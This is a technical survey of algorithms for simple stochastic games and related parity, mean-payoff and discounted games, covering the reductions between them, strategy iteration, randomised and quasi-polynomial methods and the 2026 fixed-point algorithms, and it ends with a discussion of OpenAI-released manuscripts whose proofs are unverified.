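Games with few chance states can be solved quickly even if the players control many states. *Solving simple stochastic games with few coin toss positions* (Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen, 2011) gives an algorithm that starts by assigning every chance state the value 0. In each round, it treats the chance states as final states with their assigned values, solves the remaining game, which has no chance, and then replaces each chance state's value with the average of its two successors' values. With $r$ chance states, a number of rounds proportional to $r2^r$ brings the assigned values so close to the true ones that rounding each up to the next fraction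 with a denominator of at most $4^r$ gives the true value exactly. The running time is exponential only in $r$ when the coins are fair. For other probabilities, it can also grow exponentially with the number of digits in them.

In any game, it is easy to decide whether a state's value is above 0 or equal to 1. The backward search with chance states included finds every state with a value above 0. To find the states with value 1, Bertrand and colleagues remove the states of value 0 and every state from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding them, then repeat the search on the remaining states until no more are removed. A designer can therefore find out in polynomial time whether an agent can succeed with probability 1, but no polynomial-time method is known for a target of 0.99.

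The remaining easy case is a game in which only one player has choices. This is an MDP, and one of the linear programs above solves it. Two players are harder because a linear program can push its unknowns in only one direction. Minimising a value that must be at least each successor's value gives the maximum of those values, and maximising one that must be at most each successor's value gives the minimum. A two-player game needs maxima at one player's positions and minima at the other's.

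The number certificates show the same obstacle geometrically. For an agent state with two successors, the condition is $x\le\max(a,b)$, which means $x\le a$ or $x\le b$. The triples $(x,a,b)=(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$ both satisfy it, but their midpoint, $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, does not. The set of valid certificates is therefore not convex, and linear programming works only on convex sets. A strategy for the agent picks one successor for each "or", which leaves an ordinary linear program. An agent with 50 two-way choices has $2^{50}$ such programs, about $10^{15}$, and the certificate identifies which one to solve.

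Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues show that the single-player case, in which the equations have maxima but no minima, can be solved in polynomial time even if the coefficients are not probabilities, provided that they are non-negative and the system is stopping. If the coefficients may be negative, even the stopping case is at least as hard as solving a simple stochastic game, because the opponent's minima can be written as maxima using $\min(a,b)=-\max(-a,-b)$. If the coefficients are non-negative but may add up to more than 1, and the system need not be stopping, the question becomes NP-complete.

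### The reduction to semidefinite programming

In work presented in 2025, Bodirsky and colleagues found a way to make the certificates convex. They translate the threshold question into the feasibility problem for semidefinite programs, which is to decide whether a set of constraints has any solution. Semidefinite programs are linear programs that can also require a symmetric matrix to be positive semidefinite. For a two-by-two matrix with $A$ and $B$ on the diagonal and $X$ off the diagonal, this means that $A,B\ge 0$ and $X^2\le AB$.

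The translation replaces each number $x$ in the number certificates for a stopping game by $X=L^x$, where $L$ is a huge constant. An average then becomes a product, so $x\le\tfrac12(a+b)$ turns into $X^2\le AB$, the constraint just described. The troublesome condition $x\le\max(a,b)$ is replaced by the linear condition $X\le A+B$. This is slightly looser, because $A+B$ can be up to twice the larger term, but on the original scale a factor of 2 adds only $\log_L 2$, which is negligible when $L$ is large enough.

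"Large enough" here means doubly exponential, so writing $L$ out would take exponentially many digits. Instead, constraints can define it by repeated squaring. If $y_0=2$ and each $y_{i+1}$ must be at least $y_i^2$, then twenty constraints make $y_{20}$ at least $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$. These constraints set only a lower limit, so Bodirsky and colleagues fix $L$ exactly by adding the constraints of the dual program, a companion problem whose optimum equals the smallest number the chain allows. The whole translation takes polynomial time.

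A polynomial-time algorithm for semidefinite feasibility would therefore give one for simple stochastic games, mean-payoff games and parity games. Nobody has such an algorithm, and semidefinite feasibility looks harder than the games. It is not known to be in NP, it lies either in both NP and coNP or in neither, and it is at least as hard as PosSLP. Bodirsky and colleagues cite polynomial space as its general upper bound, while the games now have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, so translating a game is not at present a good way to solve it. The reduction may be more useful for producing difficult test cases. Researchers have used specially built parity games to show that several well-known versions of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, can take exponentially many steps. Hard games may expose similar weaknesses in semidefinite solvers.

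## How are parity, mean-payoff and discounted games turned into simple stochastic games?

A parity game becomes a simple stochastic game in three steps. The priorities become rewards, the long-run average of the rewards becomes a discounted sum, and the discounting becomes a small chance, at every move, that the play ends in the goal or in failure. Each step preserves the winner, so a program that solves simple stochastic games can also decide whether an agent can keep meeting a requirement forever.

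### From a specification to a parity objective

No finite part of a play shows whether every request is eventually answered, so this requirement cannot be stated as reaching a goal. A small automaton can track it by moving to a state called "waiting" when a request arrives and to one called "idle" when an answer goes out. Once the game's state includes the automaton's state, waiting states get priority 1 and idle states priority 2, as in the server example.

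With two clients, requests can overlap so that at least one is always open, even though each is eventually answered. An automaton that only checks for moments with no open request would wrongly count this as a failure. To avoid this, the automaton keeps a pointer that stays on one client until that client has no open request, then moves to the other. States in which the pointer is on the second client and that client has no open request get priority 2, and all others get priority 1. The automaton has eight states, because each client either has an open request or doesn't, and the pointer has two positions.

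The automaton must be deterministic, meaning that each state and input lead to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton could guess which request will go unanswered, but that depends on moves the environment has not yet chosen.

Chatterjee and Fijalkow (2011), in *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games*, recall that this translation works for every $\omega$-regular condition, meaning any condition on infinite plays that a finite automaton can recognise. Every temporal-logic formula defines such a condition. But the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so this translation may take far more computation than the three steps after it, which are all polynomial.

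### From parity to mean payoff

Take a parity game with $n$ states and no chance states. Each time the token leaves a state of priority $p$, the agent receives

$$w=(-n)^p,$$

which is a gain if $p$ is even and a loss if $p$ is odd. The agent wins the parity game exactly when its average reward is above 0.

When both players use positional strategies, the play runs into a cycle that contains each state at most once, and the long-run average is the average over that cycle. Let $p\ge 1$ be the largest priority on the cycle. If $p$ is even, one state contributes $n^p$ and the at most $n-1$ others lose at most $n^{p-1}$ each, so the total is at least

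$$n^p-(n-1)\,n^{p-1}=n^{p-1}>0.$$

If $p$ is odd, the same sum with the signs reversed is negative. If every priority on the cycle is 0, every reward is 1. Both kinds of game have positional optimal strategies, so the winner is the same in both. The sum is a non-zero whole number, so the average is at least $1/n$ away from 0, which we use in the next step.

Chatterjee and Fijalkow credit the translation to Jurdziński (1998). They use the convention that the smallest priority decides the winner, as do most papers on these reductions. Subtracting every priority from a fixed even number converts between this convention and the one where the largest priority decides.

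Some problems are naturally mean-payoff games. Zwick and Paterson (1996), in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, describe a system that incurs a cost for each request it serves and each change of its internal state. If an adversary chooses the requests, the worst average cost per request is the value of a mean-payoff game.

### From mean payoff to discounted payoff

A discounted game with factor $\lambda$ has payoff $(1-\lambda)\sum_i\lambda^i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the reward for move $i$, counted from 0. This is also an average, but it gives early moves more weight, which can change the winner. With four states of priorities 0 to 3, the rewards are 1, −4, 16 and −64. Suppose the token starts at priority 3, moves to priority 0 and stays there. The agent wins the parity game, and the mean payoff is 1. With $\lambda=3/4$, the discounted payoff is $-16+\tfrac34$, because the first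 reward has weight $\tfrac14$.

Zwick and Paterson prove that the factor

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{4n^3W}$$

is close enough to 1, where $W$ is the largest absolute reward. To see why, first add $W$ to every reward so that none is negative, and let the agent play its best strategy for the average. The play is a path and then a cycle, with at most $n$ states between them. Discounting costs the agent at most a fraction $n(1-\lambda)$ of its shifted average, which is at most $2W$. The same argument for the environment bounds the error on the other side, so the mean-payoff value $v$ and the discounted value $v_\lambda$ satisfy

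$$|v_\lambda-v|\le 2n(1-\lambda)W=\frac{1}{2n^2}.$$

The average is at least $1/n$ away from 0, so $v_\lambda$ has the same sign. Rounding $v_\lambda$ to the nearest fraction with denominator at most $n$ gives the exact average, which is itself such a fraction. If only the sign is needed, $\lambda = 1-1/(4n^2W)$ is enough.

Chatterjee and Fijalkow print the discount factor as $1-W/(4n^3)$, but $W$, the largest reward, belongs in the denominator. For $n=4$ and $W=64$, the printed formula gives 3/4, the factor that gave the wrong winner above. The correct factor is $1-1/(4n^3W) = 1-1/16384$, which gives a payoff of about 0.996.

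### From discounted payoff to a simple stochastic game

The last step turns rewards into probabilities. It rescales each reward to a number between 0 and 1,

$$r=\frac{w+W}{2W},$$

and puts a chance state on every move. With probability $\lambda$ the token continues to the successor the player chose. With probability $(1-\lambda)r$ it goes to the goal, and with probability $(1-\lambda)(1-r)$ to failure.

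The value of an agent state $s$ in the new game satisfies $x(s)=\max_t\,[(1-\lambda)r+\lambda x(t)]$, and the value of an environment state satisfies the same equation with a minimum. The values of the rescaled discounted game satisfy the same equations. Because the new game is stopping, these equations have only one solution, so the two games have the same values. A discounted value of 0 before rescaling corresponds to a value of 1/2 in the new game, and the agent wins the original parity game from $s$ exactly when $x(s)>1/2$.

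In the example, each move ends the play with probability 1/16384, the chance of fourteen heads in a row. Seven more tosses can then choose between goal and failure. Zwick and Paterson show that any rational probability can be produced with a number of fair coins proportional to the digits needed to write it, so the construction stays polynomial however small $1-\lambda$ becomes. A game with $n$ states and $m$ moves becomes one with $n+m$ states, plus the goal and failure states.

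### What a factor so close to 1 does to a solver

The play in the example lasts 16,384 moves on average, although the original game has only four states. If the token stays at the state of priority 0 forever, the agent wins the parity game, and the value of the simple stochastic game is 65/128, or about 0.508. In that case, a solver that starts from 0 and applies the equations repeatedly needs about 68,000 rounds before its estimate exceeds 1/2. If it stops once no value changes by more than one millionth in a round, it does so after about 56,000 rounds, with an estimate of 0.491, and wrongly reports that the environment wins.

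The number of rounds grows with $1/(1-\lambda)$, which Soleymani and Farina note can be exponential in the size of the input. With 100 states and priorities up to 10, $1/(1-\lambda)$ is $4\times10^{26}$. That number has only 89 binary digits, so the translation can be computed quickly, even though simple iteration on the result would take far too many rounds.

### A shortcut for games without chance

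Chatterjee and Fijalkow turn parity games directly into simple stochastic games. They give each state its own number $j$, working down from the highest priority. The first number is 4 if that priority is even and 5 if it is odd, and each later state gets the next higher number that matches its priority's parity. Whenever the token is about to enter the state numbered $j$, the play ends with probability $2^{-j}$, in the goal if $j$ is even and in failure if it is odd.

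When a path leads into a cycle, the token visits no state twice before it reaches the most important state on the cycle, so the chance that the play ends this early is at most $\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{32}+\dots=\tfrac18$. After that, on each trip round the cycle, the rightful winner wins with probability at least $2^{-j}$, where $j$ is the number of the most important state. The other player wins with probability at most $(\tfrac12+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{32}+\dots)\,2^{-j}=\tfrac23\cdot2^{-j}$. The rightful winner therefore wins at least $\tfrac35$ of the plays that get this far, and at least $\tfrac78\cdot\tfrac35=\tfrac{21}{40}$ of all plays.

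| Priority | Reward | Three steps: chance of ending per move | Three steps: share of endings in the goal | One step: chance of ending, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16384 | 65/128 | 1/256, goal |
| 1 | −4 | 1/16384 | 15/32 | 1/128, failure |
| 2 | 16 | 1/16384 | 5/8 | 1/64, goal |
| 3 | −64 | 1/16384 | 0 | 1/32, failure |

In this example the one-step game ends within 256 moves on average, and its values are well away from 1/2. This advantage does not hold in general. Chatterjee and Fijalkow give their game's size as $O(m\log n)$, but that counts only the digits of the exponent $j$. Written as an ordinary fraction, each probability can take about $2n$ binary digits. With 100 states the smallest probability can be $2^{-202}$, far below the $1/(4\times10^{26})$ of the three-step version with priorities up to 10.

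### When the game already has chance states

Both constructions rely on the play settling into a simple cycle, so they can fail when the game has chance states. Suppose the token reaches a state of priority 2 after two heads in a row and then starts again, and the two coin-tossing states have priority 1. The token reaches priority 2 infinitely often with probability 1, so the agent wins. But two heads in a row take six tosses on average, so each reward of 9 comes with an average of six rewards of −3, and the average reward per step is −9/7. The one-step construction also fails, giving the agent a value below 0.4.

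Stochastic games therefore need much smaller probabilities. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, show that an optimal strategy for the discounted game is also optimal for the average if

$$\lambda\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{(n!)^2\,2^{2n+3}M^{2n^2}},$$

where $M$ bounds every numerator and denominator in the game. They fix two pairs of positional strategies and compare the payoffs. The sign of the difference is the sign of a polynomial in $1-\lambda$ with whole-number coefficients, and such a polynomial cannot change sign very close to 0. Beyond the bound, the ranking of strategies no longer depends on $\lambda$. For four states, fair coins and rewards of at most 2, the bound is about $1-2\times10^{-16}$, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic can barely tell from 1. Without chance states, Zwick and Paterson's formula would give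 $1-1/512$.

From there the last step works as before, with one chance state for each action. (The printed version of this step swaps $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Play has to continue with probability $\lambda$.)

In the other direction, a simple stochastic game becomes a stochastic mean-payoff game if only the goal carries a reward, and a stochastic parity game if the goal has priority 2 and every other state has priority 1.

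Andersson and Miltersen (2009) combined these results to prove that solving any of five kinds of game is polynomial-time equivalent to solving any other: simple stochastic games, stochastic parity games, stochastic mean-payoff games, stochastic discounted games, and games that end in states with various payoffs. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them, used as a subroutine, would solve all the others in polynomial time. For mean-payoff games, the equivalence holds whether the numbers in the input are written in binary or in unary, where 64 takes 64 symbols.

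The point about unary numbers is surprising because Zwick and Paterson solve mean-payoff games without chance in time proportional to $n^3mW$, which is polynomial if the rewards are small. Gurvich and Miltersen observe that a similar algorithm for games with chance would put every game on the list in P.

### The direct reduction of 2025

The route from stochastic parity games still ran through mean-payoff and discounted games. Chatterjee and Fijalkow believed that a direct one existed but could not prove it. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou (2025), in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, keep the one-step construction and choose new probabilities. With $M$ now the largest denominator of a transition probability, the play ends with probability

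$$\alpha_k=\left(\frac{1}{16\,(n!)^2M^{2n^2+n}+1}\right)^{k+1}$$

when the token enters a state of rank $k$, where 0 is the most important rank and even ranks favour the agent.

The proof uses the fact that if two pairs of positional strategies give the agent different chances of winning the parity game, those chances differ by more than $\varepsilon=1/((n!)^2M^{2n^2})$. The probabilities $\alpha_k$ are so small that the new game shifts each chance by less than $\varepsilon/2$, so it cannot reverse the order of two strategies. Every optimal strategy in the new game is therefore optimal in the parity game. A strategy that is optimal in the parity game may not be optimal in the new game, because the new game may separate strategies that tie in the parity game. To get the parity game's exact value, the solver finds an optimal strategy in the new game and evaluates it in the parity game.

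The resulting game has size $O(n^5\log M)$ in binary. For four states and fair coins, $\alpha_0$ is about $1.6\times10^{-15}$, and each further rank multiplies it by the same factor. Berthon and colleagues doubt that their reduction will be efficient in practice. *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (Phalakarn and Hasuo, 2026) avoids the translation by computing lower and upper bounds directly on the parity game.

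### Which way the reductions run

A reduction from one game to another shows that the second is at least as hard. Parity games reduce to mean-payoff games, mean-payoff games to discounted games, and discounted games to simple stochastic games, where the first three kinds of game have no chance states. No polynomial-time reduction is known in the opposite direction at any of these steps, and Zwick and Paterson believe that mean-payoff games are strictly easier than simple stochastic games. Berthon and colleagues do, however, cite a translation that removes the chance states from a parity game when the only question is whether the agent can win with probability 1.

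An algorithm for simple stochastic games therefore also solves the games that reduce to them, but the converse does not hold. Parity games without chance have had quasi-polynomial algorithms since 2017, but these did not carry over to simple stochastic games. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm solves simple stochastic games, so its quasi-polynomial bound applies to every game in this section.

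## How fast can the value be computed?

An agent with two moves in each of $n$ states has $2^n$ positional strategies, and a solver can find the best one by solving an MDP for each. Faster methods skip most of them. Strategy iteration repeatedly moves to a better strategy and works well in practice, although it can take exponentially many steps. The 2026 algorithms search directly for the list of values instead of a strategy. They are the first deterministic algorithms to solve simple stochastic games in less than exponential time.

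### Strategy iteration

Strategy iteration, also known as policy iteration, improves one player's strategy step by step. For the agent it works like this:

1. Take any positional strategy $\sigma$.
2. Compute the value of every state when the environment plays its best response to $\sigma$. The environment faces an MDP, so linear programming does this in polynomial time.
3. Look for agent states with a successor worth more than the one $\sigma$ picks. Switch one or more of these states to the better successor and go back to step 2.
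4. If there are no such states, stop, because $\sigma$ is optimal.

In the gate game, suppose the agent begins by always walking to the gate. The environment never opens it, so the start and the gate are worth 0. The safe route is worth 1/2, so the agent switches to it. The start and the gate are now both worth 1/2, no successor is worth more, and the procedure stops.

A switch never lowers a value. Under the new strategy, the old value of the current state never falls on average, whatever the environment does. The token also cannot circle forever among states with positive old values. Such a circle could not include a switched state, because the old value rises there, so it would use only the old strategy's moves, and its states would have had an old value of 0. Each round therefore produces a strictly better strategy, so no strategy repeats. When no switches remain, the strategy's values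 satisfy the optimality equations. The true values are the least solution of these equations, and the strategy's values cannot exceed them, so the two are equal.

The same procedure can fail for the environment. Suppose that the start leads to two gates and the environment opens both, so the agent wins with probability 3/4. Closing both gates would cut this to 1/2, but closing only one changes nothing because the agent uses the other. The procedure finds no single switch that helps, so it stops at the wrong answer. Zwick (2026) notes in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* that this can happen in games without discounting, and that adding a second number to each value to break ties fixes it. A leak also fixes it. If the trip back from a closed gate destroys the agent once in a hundred times, closing one gate lowers that gate's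 value from 0.75 to 0.7425. This counts as an improvement for the environment, and the procedure goes on to close the other gate.

### Slow cases and random noise

In 2009 Oliver Friedmann constructed parity games on which strategy iteration goes through exponentially many strategies, much as a binary counter goes through its numbers. John Fearnley extended the result to MDPs a year later. Linear programming solves MDPs in polynomial time, so other methods may quickly solve a game that is slow for strategy iteration.

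Games that are slow to solve seem to be rare outside proofs. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) offers an explanation for games without chance states. In its model, an adversary chooses the graph and a reward between −1 and 1 for each move, and then a small random number changes each reward. The paper proves that a version of strategy iteration has a polynomial expected running time on the changed game. The polynomial grows with the size of the graph and as the noise shrinks. A slow game must therefore have rewards so finely tuned that small random errors in them would almost certainly make it easy to solve.

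A 2011 paper claimed the result for mean-payoff games but was later retracted. Loff and Skomra proved it in 2024 for games in which all states have the same value, but their time bound holds only with high probability. This is weaker than a bound on the expected time, because the noise is drawn only once and a solver that hits one of the rare bad cases cannot draw new noise and start again. Loff and Skomra also proved a result for all graphs in 2026, independently of Asadi and colleagues.

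The noise model does not cover the parity games of the previous section. With 100 states and priorities up to 10, the translation into rewards gives $10^{20}$ to a state of priority 10 and 1 to a state of priority 0. After scaling to the range from −1 to 1, the smaller reward is $10^{-20}$, so almost any noise would be far larger and could change the winner.

Chance states are a further obstacle. Asadi and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that strategy iteration can take more than polynomial time on MDPs, even after random noise is added. Strategy iteration therefore has no guarantee of polynomial time under random noise on simple stochastic games, although another algorithm might.

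### Random choices

A solver that makes random choices can avoid the exponential worst case. Random-Action-Removal, the algorithm in Zwick's title, starts from any strategy of the agent. It picks a random move that the strategy doesn't use, deletes it and solves the smaller game in the same way. If switching to the deleted move cannot improve the resulting strategy, that strategy is optimal in the whole game. Otherwise the algorithm makes the switch and starts again on the whole game from the improved strategy.

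Suppose the agent has $n$ states with two moves each, so that $n$ moves are unused. Each gives a smaller game without that move. Rank these games by how good the agent's best strategy in them is, from worst to best. If the algorithm deletes the move ranked $i$ and later switches to it, its new strategy beats everything the agent can do in the $i$ lowest-ranked games. All later strategies must then use the $i$ moves missing from those games, which settles $i$ states for good. Each rank is equally likely, so the expected number of switches $t(n)$ satisfies

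$$t(n)\ \le\ t(n-1)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1+t(n-i)\bigr),$$

where $t(n-1)$ is the cost of solving the smaller game. This gives a bound of $e^{2\sqrt n}$. For $n=100$ that is about $5\times10^8$, compared with about $10^{30}$ strategies. The average is over the algorithm's own choices, so the bound holds for every game, including Friedmann's.

The idea comes from linear programming. In 1992, Kalai and, independently, Matoušek, Sharir and Welzl found randomised versions of the simplex method that run in subexponential time. Ludwig adapted the idea in 1995 to games with two moves per state. *A combinatorial strongly subexponential strategy improvement algorithm for mean payoff games* (Björklund and Vorobyov, 2007) uses a related strategy improvement method to solve mean-payoff games in subexponential time, with a bound that does not depend on the size of the rewards.

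For games with $m$ moves in total, the older analysis of Random-Action-Removal gave a bound of $e^{O(\sqrt{n\ln(m/\sqrt n)})}$. In July 2026 Zwick improved it to $e^{O(\sqrt{n\ln(m/n)})}$ without changing the algorithm. If each state has a fixed number of moves, the exponent falls from order $\sqrt{n\ln n}$ to order $\sqrt n$. The new analysis uses the fact that every move belongs to one state, so deleting or settling moves sometimes removes a whole state from the problem. The 1992 analysis did not use this, because general linear programs have no such structure. Hansen and Zwick had reached the same bound in 2015 with a much more complicated algorithm.

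### Parity games in quasi-polynomial time

*Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) gave a faster algorithm for parity games without chance states. The algorithm adds a small record of the play so far to the state, which turns the parity game into a game of reaching a goal.

The record tracks evidence that the agent is winning. Suppose some moments of the play are marked so that the largest priority between each marked moment and the next is even. If there are more than $n$ marks, two of them fall on the same state, and the play between them is a loop whose largest priority is even. An environment following a winning positional strategy never allows such a loop, so it is safe to declare the agent the winner.

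The record keeps at most one priority for each of the lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to about $n$, because storing all the marks would take too much space. It combines two sequences of marks into one of twice the length, as a binary counter carries a digit. With $d$ priorities it needs about $\log n\cdot\log d$ bits, so the enlarged game has about $n^{O(\log d)}$ states. The enlarged game has no chance moves, so the backward search from the goal solves it.

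A short record of this kind does not preserve the sum of the rewards, which decides the winner of a mean-payoff game. Later work indicated that the quasi-polynomial methods for parity games do not extend to mean-payoff games. Ohlmann reported in *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games* (March 2026) that there was still no known deterministic subexponential algorithm for them. The best deterministic bound that did not depend polynomially on the size of the rewards was about $2^{n/2}$.

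### Searching for the values directly

The algorithms that changed this, the first of them in April 2026, treat the list of values as an unknown point in space. Let $f$ be the right-hand side of the optimality equations after each move is given a small chance $\gamma$ of ending the play, called the leak. It maps a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one per state, to another such list. The distance between two lists is the largest difference at any one state. Maxima, minima and averages never increase this distance, and the leak multiplies it by at most $1-\gamma$. A function with this property is called a contraction and has exactly one fixed point, a list $x^*$ with $f(x^*)=x^*$. Here $x^*$ holds the values of the leaky game.

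Repeatedly applying $f$ converges to $x^*$, but each application may reduce the error by a factor of only $1-\gamma$, and $\gamma$ can be exponentially small. Chen, Li and Yannakakis showed in 2024 that far fewer evaluations are enough. If $f(c)\neq c$, then moving $c$ slightly towards $f(c)$ brings it closer to $x^*$, which rules out every point that the move does not bring $c$ closer to. They proved that the remaining candidates always include a point $c$ for which this rules out at least half of their volume, whatever the value of $f(c)$. Reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of evaluations at most proportional to $d^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which they later reduced to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. However, finding each point by brute force could take time $(1/\varepsilon)^d$.

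*Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* (Feodorov and Haslebacher, 2026) replaces the brute force with an exact calculation of the remaining volume, which is possible because each evaluation rules out a union of pyramids with their tips at $c$. The algorithm also uses a point whose evaluation rules out only a fraction $1/(4d)$ of that volume. This keeps the number of evaluations polynomial, but the computing time is still exponential in $d$.

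A decomposition theorem then lets Feodorov and Haslebacher reduce computation time by using more evaluations. It combines a solver for $a$ coordinates with a solver for $b$ coordinates into one for $a+b$. The outer solver fixes values for the $b$ coordinates, the inner solver finds a fixed point of the rest given those values, and the outer solver receives the $b$ coordinates of $f$ at the combined point. This multiplies the two solvers' numbers of evaluations, but not the times of their slow computations. The $d$ states can therefore be split into about $\sqrt d$ blocks of $\sqrt d$ states. The computation for each block is exponential only in about $\sqrt d$, and so is the total number of evaluations, which is a product of about $\sqrt d$ polynomial factors.

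The theorem is difficult because the inner problem can have many solutions, and careless choices among them would give the outer solver answers that no contraction could produce. In *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) solve this by choosing each new inner solution so that its distance from every earlier one is at most the distance between the corresponding outer proposals. Each such condition confines the solution to a box with sides parallel to the axes. Such boxes all share a common point when every two of them overlap, as they do here, so a suitable solution always exists.

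For simple stochastic games, this gives a deterministic algorithm that runs in time $2^{O(\sqrt n\log n)}$, as stated by Chen and colleagues. Feodorov and Haslebacher's own bound has one more factor of $\log n$ in the exponent. Chen and colleagues also simplify the method by using the fact that the points that halve the volume are fixed points of another function that never increases distances, so an older fixed-point algorithm can find them without calculating volumes.

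### The shrinking cube

Soleymani and Farina's algorithm of October 2026 keeps a cube that contains $x^*$ and shrinks it each round. The cube has two faces for each state, which are a lower and an upper limit on that state's value. If the cube has side $D$, a round moves one of each state's two faces inwards by $D/8$, so the side shrinks to $7D/8$. Reaching an accuracy of $2^{-100}$ takes about 520 rounds.

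If the label on the lower face is "far", the lower limit goes up, and if it is "near", the upper limit comes down. The label matters only when the state's true value lies within $D/8$ of one of the faces. In a cube from 0 to 1, a value of 0.95 needs the label "far", because lowering the upper limit to 0.875 would exclude it, while either label is safe for a value of 0.4.

Checking whether $f$ raises or lowers the number at a state is not enough to find the label. In the gate game with a leak, if the start is set to 0.6 and the gate to 0.7, applying $f$ raises the start to 0.7, although its true value is 0.5, because the number at the gate is too high.

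The check does work for the faces nearest to and farthest from $x^*$. Let $t=D/2$, let $q$ be the centre of the cube and let $r$ be its distance from $x^*$. These two faces belong to the state where $x^*$ is farthest from the centre, and their distances from $x^*$ are $t-r$ and $t+r$. Since $f$ is a contraction, $f(q)$ is within $(1-\gamma)r$ of $x^*$, so for this state $f(q)$ and $x^*$ are on the same side of the centre. Labelling each face by whether its distance from $f(q)$ is less or more than $t$ therefore gives the right label for every face whose distance from $x^*$ is within $\gamma r$ of the smallest or the largest. But if $\gamma$ is $2^{-100}$, these correct labels cover only a tiny part of the cube, and the algorithm needs correct labels across an eighth of it.

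### Boosting the labels and halving the problem

The algorithm can move any face by a chosen amount and query the labels again. It could push the extreme faces towards the rest by one sliver at a time, querying after each push, until the labels cover the whole eighth. This would take about $1/\gamma$ rounds, no better than applying $f$ repeatedly.

Soleymani and Farina instead use boosting, a machine learning technique that combines many unreliable classifiers by a vote. After each round, the examples that the latest classifier got wrong gain weight and the others lose weight. If each classifier is right on examples carrying at least three quarters of the weight, the majority vote is right on every example after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of examples. Ordinary boosting uses the right answers to set the weights, but here they are unknown.

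The algorithm works around this by tracking only an upper limit on the total weight of the faces near each extreme. To deal with the far faces, it asks for labels and pushes the faces labelled "far" towards $x^*$, 64 times in all, by 1/32 of the desired margin each time. One of two things happens:

- If every push catches the farthest faces, they end up moving by at least the full margin, and the algorithm can label them "far" for certain.
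- If some push misses them, more than three quarters of the weight limit must lie very close to the extreme. A single call that asks for half the margin then labels all of that weight correctly, as boosting requires, and the weight limit falls by a factor of $\sqrt3/2$.

The procedure handles the near faces the same way, but in the opposite direction. To get the labels used in the pushes, it calls itself with a smaller margin and a smaller weight limit, so the recursion ends. The number of calls to the simple labelling is now a power of $\log(1/\gamma)$, with an exponent proportional to $\log d$, instead of growing with $1/\gamma$ itself.

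Moving the faces turns the cube into a box with unequal sides, and reading labels off the centre no longer works. The centre may be most wrong for a state with a narrow range, and that state's faces need not be among the farthest from $x^*$. The algorithm sorts the states by the widths of their ranges and splits them at the median. It solves for the narrower states while holding all other states at the centre of their ranges, and then solves for the wider states in the same way. It combines the two solutions into one point, applies $f$ to it and reads off the labels.

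This works because holding the other states at the centre causes an error in the narrow states smaller than the error in the others. If a narrow state still has the largest error after the algorithm adjusts its solution, then either the adjustment shows that a far face exists, or some state with at least the median width has an even larger error and a far face. The same argument with the roles reversed gives a near face for the wide states.

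Each subproblem has at most half the states, so the halving goes about $\log_2 d$ levels deep. Every level multiplies the work by a factor with an exponent proportional to $\log d$, which gives a total of

$$\left(\log\frac1{\gamma\varepsilon}\right)^{O(\log^2 d)}.$$

For simple stochastic games, $\log(1/(\gamma\varepsilon))$ is polynomial in the size of the game, so the running time is $2^{O(\log^3 n)}$ when the input has size polynomial in $n$. The algorithm only needs to evaluate a function that never increases distances, so it also approximates the values of Shapley's games, in which both players move at the same time.

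### The OpenAI manuscripts

Soleymani and Farina list four OpenAI manuscripts from the same month that claim quasi-polynomial algorithms for related games. Two are about mean-payoff games without chance, one with a deterministic algorithm and the other with a randomised one. The third gives a deterministic algorithm for mean-payoff games with chance states, and the fourth is about mean-payoff parity games, in which the agent must meet a parity objective as well as earn a good average. *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff parity games* (Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić, 2018) had already solved mean-payoff parity games in quasi-polynomial time when the rewards are small whole numbers, but the algorithm's running time grows with the rewards themselves, not with their number of digits.

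If the proof in Soleymani and Farina's manuscript on games with chance is correct, it would give a second quasi-polynomial algorithm for the threshold question, because mean-payoff games with chance are polynomial-time equivalent to simple stochastic games. Unlike the OpenAI algorithms, theirs does not rely on monotonicity, the fact that raising the numbers on the right-hand side of the equations never lowers the left-hand side.

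The four manuscripts are among 722 that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that a single unreleased model produced them, mostly from one prompt. Three days after the release, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three papers in algebraic geometry because of a misplaced minus sign. OpenAI claimed that about 42% of the papers had proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. But a computer cannot check that the Lean statement matches the claim in the paper, and some of the Lean statements appeared weaker. The column describes outside checks of papers on tilings and black holes but none of the game manuscripts, so their results are best treated as claims. Soleymani and Farina cite the manuscripts but don't report checking the proofs.

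### Why solvers do not use the new algorithms

A quasi-polynomial bound guarantees little for games of ordinary size. The table compares the exponents of 2 in the worst-case bounds for $n$ states with two moves each, with logarithms to base 2. Zwick's bound has an explicit constant. The constants in the two 2026 bounds are unknown, so the table sets them to 1, which makes those bounds look better than they are.

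| Method | Number of steps | Exponent for $n=1{,}024$ | Exponent for $n=65{,}536$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every strategy | $2^n$ | 1,024 | 65,536 |
| Random-Action-Removal, on average | $e^{2\sqrt n}$ | 92 | 739 |
| Deterministic, April 2026 | $2^{\sqrt n\log n}$ | 320 | 4,096 |
| Quasi-polynomial, October 2026 | $2^{(\log n)^3}$ | 1,000 | 4,096 |

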